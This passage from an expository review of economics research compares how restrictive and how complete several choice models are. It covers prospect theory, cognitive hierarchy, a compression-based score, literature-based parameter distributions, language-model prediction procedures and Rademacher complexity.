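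The formula printed in 2020 leaves out the step that converts utility back into money. This matters whenever *α* is free, so these figures should be compared with later ones carefully. The main finding seems to survive, since Fudenberg and colleagues still find in their 2026 article that prospect theory performs "strikingly well" on the real data. Einsiedler reports that restrictiveness in that article ranges from 0.28 to 0.92 across versions of prospect theory and a rival, and differs widely between versions with the same number of parameters.

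### First moves in games

The cognitive hierarchy model describes how people play a game they have not played before. Level 0 players choose at random, level 1 players choose the best response to level 0, and players at each higher level respond to a mixture of the levels below. Players' levels follow a Poisson distribution, whose mean is the model's only parameter.

Fudenberg and colleagues tested this model on 466 games in which each player has three actions, with equal probabilities as the baseline. The invented behaviours had to satisfy only two conditions. Players could not choose an action more than a third of the time if another action was always better, and they had to choose an action at least a third of the time if it was always best.

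| Model | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive hierarchy | 0.436 | 0.915 |
| Everyone at level 1, with logit errors | 0.727 | 0.930 |
| Cognitive hierarchy with logit errors | 0.729 | 0.822 |

The cognitive hierarchy model predicts real behaviour less completely than prospect theory does, but little of its success comes from flexibility. None of the three models reduced the error by more than 28% on any invented behaviour. The model that puts everyone at level 1 does better than the plain cognitive hierarchy model on both measures, which suggests that many people think very little about what their opponent will do.

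The gap between 0.29 for prospect theory and 0.915 for cognitive hierarchy comes partly from how the play in the games was invented. Most of that play had nothing to do with the payoffs, so any theory in which payoffs matter would probably fit it badly. Comparisons between models of the same games are safer.

Even those comparisons can leave it unclear which model is better. Adding the full hierarchy to the level-1 model, for example, raises completeness by 0.002 but lowers restrictiveness by 0.108. *Theory as Data Compression* (Cueva, 2026) proposes a single score based on how briefly a model lets one describe the data. It adds a term for poor fit to a penalty for complexity, and the model with the lowest score is preferred. The penalty is the natural logarithm of the sum, over all possible data sets, of the highest probability the model can give each one.

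A model that assumes a fixed ranking of three drinks can give probability 1 to any one of six choice functions, so its penalty is ln 6 ≈ 1.79. A model that can do this for all 24 choice functions has a penalty of ln 24 ≈ 3.18. If a person's choices fit a ranking, both models fit them perfectly, and the fixed-ranking model scores better because its penalty is smaller.

Cueva's penalty can also differ between models with the same number of parameters. On 50 lotteries, it is 1.88 for a two-parameter version of expected utility and 5.12 for a model with linear utility and two parameters for weighting probabilities. When Cueva simulated noisy answers from the expected utility model, two standard criteria that count parameters picked the correct model only 48% of the time, against 99% for the new score. On the data from Bruhin and colleagues, simple models of probability weighting score better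 than fuller versions of prospect theory. To get a single ranking, the modeller has to specify how likely errors of each size are, whereas restrictiveness needs only a measure of distance.

### Language models as choice models

Researchers can write down prospect theory's formula, but nobody can write down the set of predictions a language model might produce. Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026), in *Could It Have Fit Anything?*, therefore measure the restrictiveness of a whole procedure by testing it on invented data. The procedure includes the model version, the prompt and the limit on computation. They invent a rule for valuing lotteries, give the procedure some lotteries and their values under that rule, and have it predict the values of 1,000 other lotteries. Restrictiveness is the procedure's average error divided by the baseline's error.

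They compared two procedures that use Claude Sonnet 5.5, a language model made by Anthropic. In one, the model writes a prediction program without running any code. In the other, it works as an agent and can run code on the data for up to 20 rounds before returning its program. Both predicted people's answers to the 25 Zurich lotteries almost equally well, with completeness of 0.988 and 0.989. The table gives the procedures' restrictiveness for different numbers of example lotteries, averaged over 100 invented rules. TabPFN is a general-purpose prediction model for tables of data.

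| Procedure | 50 examples | 100 examples | 200 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory, *α* and *γ* free | 0.586 | 0.584 | 0.582 |
| Prospect theory, three parameters | 0.127 | 0.123 | 0.123 |
| Language model, no code execution | 0.167 | 0.328 | 0.389 |
| Agent | 0.073 | 0.025 | 0.016 |
| TabPFN | 0.018 | 0.014 | 0.012 |

With 100 examples, the agent's error on invented rules is 2.5% of the baseline's, so it would have fitted almost any smooth and orderly set of answers. Its success on the real data is therefore no evidence that people's choices have any particular structure. Two-parameter prospect theory predicts the real answers about as well and rules out far more. The real data is also public, so the language models may have seen it in training. That would raise their completeness on the real data but could not help with newly invented rules.

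A low restrictiveness score is easier to interpret than a high one. With a fixed baseline, a procedure cannot be less restrictive than the full set of rules it could return, so a low score shows that this set comes close to most of the invented rules. A high score may mean only that the procedure failed to find a good rule it could have returned.

That seems to be part of what happened to the language model without code execution. Its restrictiveness rose as it got more examples, although more information should not make a good learner worse. Only 72 of its 100 programs estimated any parameters from the data, and only 36 used all the examples. Letting the model reason at length before answering lowered its restrictiveness from 0.328 to 0.087 and left its completeness at 0.988. Telling it that it was a data scientist lowered its restrictiveness by 0.145.

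Failures matter even more in Fudenberg and colleagues' other test, where procedures predict the market shares of 24 products. The language model without code execution has a restrictiveness of 0.871, compared with 0.183 for a standard logit model and 0.026 for the agent. Only one of the language model's 200 programs estimated its parameters, while 167 used fixed or default numbers and 32 failed altogether. The programs therefore rule out a lot of behaviour without containing a strict theory of shopping.

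The choice of formula explains some of the difference in the lottery test. For the invented rules, the language model without code execution used formulas from the prospect theory family 92% of the time, while the agent did so 10% of the time. For the real answers, both used that family every time. So a procedure that can fit almost anything may still return a simple formula, whose restrictiveness researchers can measure separately.

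### Treating the usual parameter values as part of the theory

Prospect theory may look permissive partly because the test allows parameter values that few economists would expect. Einsiedler argues that the values researchers consider plausible are part of the theory, since anyone who knew the literature would use them to predict a new experiment. On this view, a theory consists of a formula, any general conditions such as preferring better lotteries, and a probability distribution over the parameters. To measure completeness, Einsiedler draws parameters from this distribution rather than fitting them to the data being predicted. The baseline is the midpoint between a lottery's two prizes.

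Restrictiveness now has two parts. One measures how far the formula is from invented answers, this time relative to the single rule that lies furthest from them on average. The other measures how narrowly the parameter distribution concentrates on some of the formula's possible predictions. If the distribution were uniform over a tenth of those predictions and excluded the rest, this part would be 0.9. Einsiedler combines the parts as

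1 − (1 − formula part)(1 − parameter part).

The table shows the results for the Zurich lotteries. Disappointment aversion is a rival theory in which people usually give the larger prize less weight than its probability, because they dislike getting less than they expected.

| | Prospect theory | Disappointment aversion | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness, fitted parameters | 0.972 | 0.626 | 0.616 |
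| Completeness, literature's parameters | 0.641 | 0.020 | 0.521 |
| Share of completeness retained | 66% | 3% | 85% |
| Restrictiveness, formula part | 0.140 | 0.281 | 0.336 |
| Restrictiveness, parameter part | 0.949 | 0.938 | 0.814 |
| Restrictiveness, combined | 0.956 | 0.956 | 0.877 |

The formulas alone rule out little behaviour, but the usual parameter values rule out most of the rest. With those values, prospect theory is more complete than expected utility and has a higher combined restrictiveness, so its fit no longer seems to come from flexibility. Disappointment aversion fits these answers moderately well after the fact but would have predicted them barely better than the midpoint rule.

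Prospect theory's ranking as more restrictive than expected utility depends on how one weights the formula and parameter parts of the score. Expected utility has the more restrictive formula but less concentrated parameters, and it would rank as more restrictive overall if the formula part had more than five times the weight of the parameter part. The parameter part also gives the maximum score to any theory with one exact parameter setting, even an arbitrary one, so it is useful only alongside completeness.

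The retained shares understate how well someone could predict from the literature. Einsiedler scores each randomly drawn rule and then averages the errors, so uncertainty about the parameters counts against the theory. An analyst who averaged the predictions first would do at least as well, and perhaps much better. When Einsiedler instead draws prospect theory's parameters evenly from the whole allowed range, averaging the errors gives a completeness of −0.495, worse than the baseline, while averaging the predictions first gives 0.811.

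Spread in a model's predictions is less of a fault if it describes real differences between people. Einsiedler therefore also treats the parameter distribution as a claim about a population, and compares the predicted range of answers with the range subjects gave. On this test, the best distribution for prospect theory has a completeness of 0.890. The best for expected utility has a completeness of 0.189, because no mixture of its parameters produces answers as varied as the subjects' answers.

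### Choosing the invented behaviours

All these results depend on which invented behaviours are eligible and how much weight each one gets. The equal-value model shows how large the effect can be:

| Eligible pairs of amounts, all equally likely | Restrictiveness of the equal-value model |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.5 |
| Pairs that differ by at most $0.20 | 0.04 |
| Pairs that differ by at least $0.80 | 0.99 |

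The model's consistent set is the same line in every row. A restrictiveness of 0.04 means that the model is nearly empty relative to pairs that are already almost equal, but not necessarily relative to all pairs.

Fudenberg and colleagues checked their result for prospect theory by making some invented answers slightly more likely than others. Across 100 such changes, restrictiveness averaged 0.30 but ranged from 0.17 to 0.41. They consider the finding robust, and prospect theory remains fairly flexible throughout. But the range is wider than the 0.20 gap between the three-parameter version and the version without *α*. The ranking of these two versions is more reliable than their exact scores, because a model with an extra free parameter always fits the same invented behaviours at least as closely.

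The later study by Fudenberg and colleagues includes stricter checks. With 100 examples, the language model without code execution was still more restrictive than three-parameter prospect theory, which was still more restrictive than the agent, even when the weight on each invented rule could fall to a third or triple. The order also stayed the same when the researchers generated the rules by a different method. The language model then scored 0.266, three-parameter prospect theory 0.126 and the agent 0.025, while the score for two-parameter prospect theory fell from 0.584 to 0.498.

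Measured restrictiveness also depends on the baseline. Einsiedler's formula scores use invented answers spread evenly between each lottery's two prizes, without requiring better lotteries to have higher values. Predicting the average payoff scores 0.484 and predicting the midpoint scores 0.25. Dividing by 0.484 makes the average payoff the baseline and gives a restrictiveness of 0.52 for the midpoint rule and 0.29 for prospect theory. The midpoint rule therefore removes 48% of the baseline's error with no parameters. Prospect theory can copy this rule by setting *α* and *δ* to 1 and *γ* close to 0, so that every probability counts as about a half. About two thirds of prospect theory's apparent flexibility in this test comes from being able to make that one prediction, which the baseline can't make.

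Finally, a model's restrictiveness depends on which errors count. In the study of market shares, mixed logit, a more elaborate model than the standard logit, comes closer to the invented shares, with a restrictiveness of 0.140 against 0.183. But when the researchers fit both models to shares and then measure the errors in their predictions of how a price change for one product affects sales of the others, mixed logit is further from the invented responses, with a restrictiveness of 0.416 against 0.267.

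### Random answers and Rademacher complexity

Ellis and Neff (2026), in *Model Complexity and Restrictiveness*, argue that the freedom to choose eligible behaviours is useful. They compare restrictiveness with Rademacher complexity, a measure from statistical learning theory of how well a model can fit pure noise. For *n* questions, write each answer as 1 or −1, and let *σ*₁, …, *σ*ₙ be random answers, each equally likely to be 1 or −1. If *f*(*x*ᵢ) is the model's answer to question *i*, the complexity is the average over random answers of

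the largest value of (1/*n*) Σ *σ*ᵢ*f*(*x*ᵢ) that any setting of the model can achieve.

For example, expected utility allows a risk-neutral person three of the four patterns of answers to the two questions about a $100 bet on rain. If the answers are random, it can match both of them three quarters of the time, which gives a value of 1. Otherwise it can match only one, which gives a value of 0. Its complexity on these questions is therefore 0.75, compared with 1 for an empty model.

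In a special case of the restrictiveness framework, all patterns of 1 and −1 are eligible and equally likely, and the discrepancy is 1 minus the average product in the formula above. Ellis and Neff prove that in this case, for a given sample of distinct questions, Rademacher complexity equals 1 minus the model's average error on the invented behaviours. Restrictiveness therefore extends this established measure by letting the analyst choose other invented behaviours and another discrepancy.

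With completely random answers, the Rademacher complexity of any model with a finite VC dimension (the largest number of questions on which the model can allow every pattern of answers) falls to zero as the number of questions grows. Expected utility and Choquet expected utility both have a finite VC dimension when the number of states is fixed, so they look equally restrictive in the limit, although Choquet expected utility is more permissive. Ellis and Neff suggest choosing eligible behaviours that Choquet expected utility allows, including some that expected utility does not. The difference between the models then remains however many questions there are.

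Rademacher complexity limits how far a model's performance on a sample can differ from its performance on new cases. Restrictiveness with other eligible behaviours does not automatically provide this guarantee, but Ellis and Neff prove that a version of it holds under certain conditions. These include a bounded, convex discrepancy and predictions that always move in the same direction when, for example, a prize increases.

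Their example also shows a drawback of this freedom. If every eligible behaviour fits Choquet expected utility, that model's restrictiveness is 0 by construction. The comparison can show that expected utility rules out more, but to measure how much Choquet expected utility itself rules out, an analyst has to include behaviours that it cannot produce.
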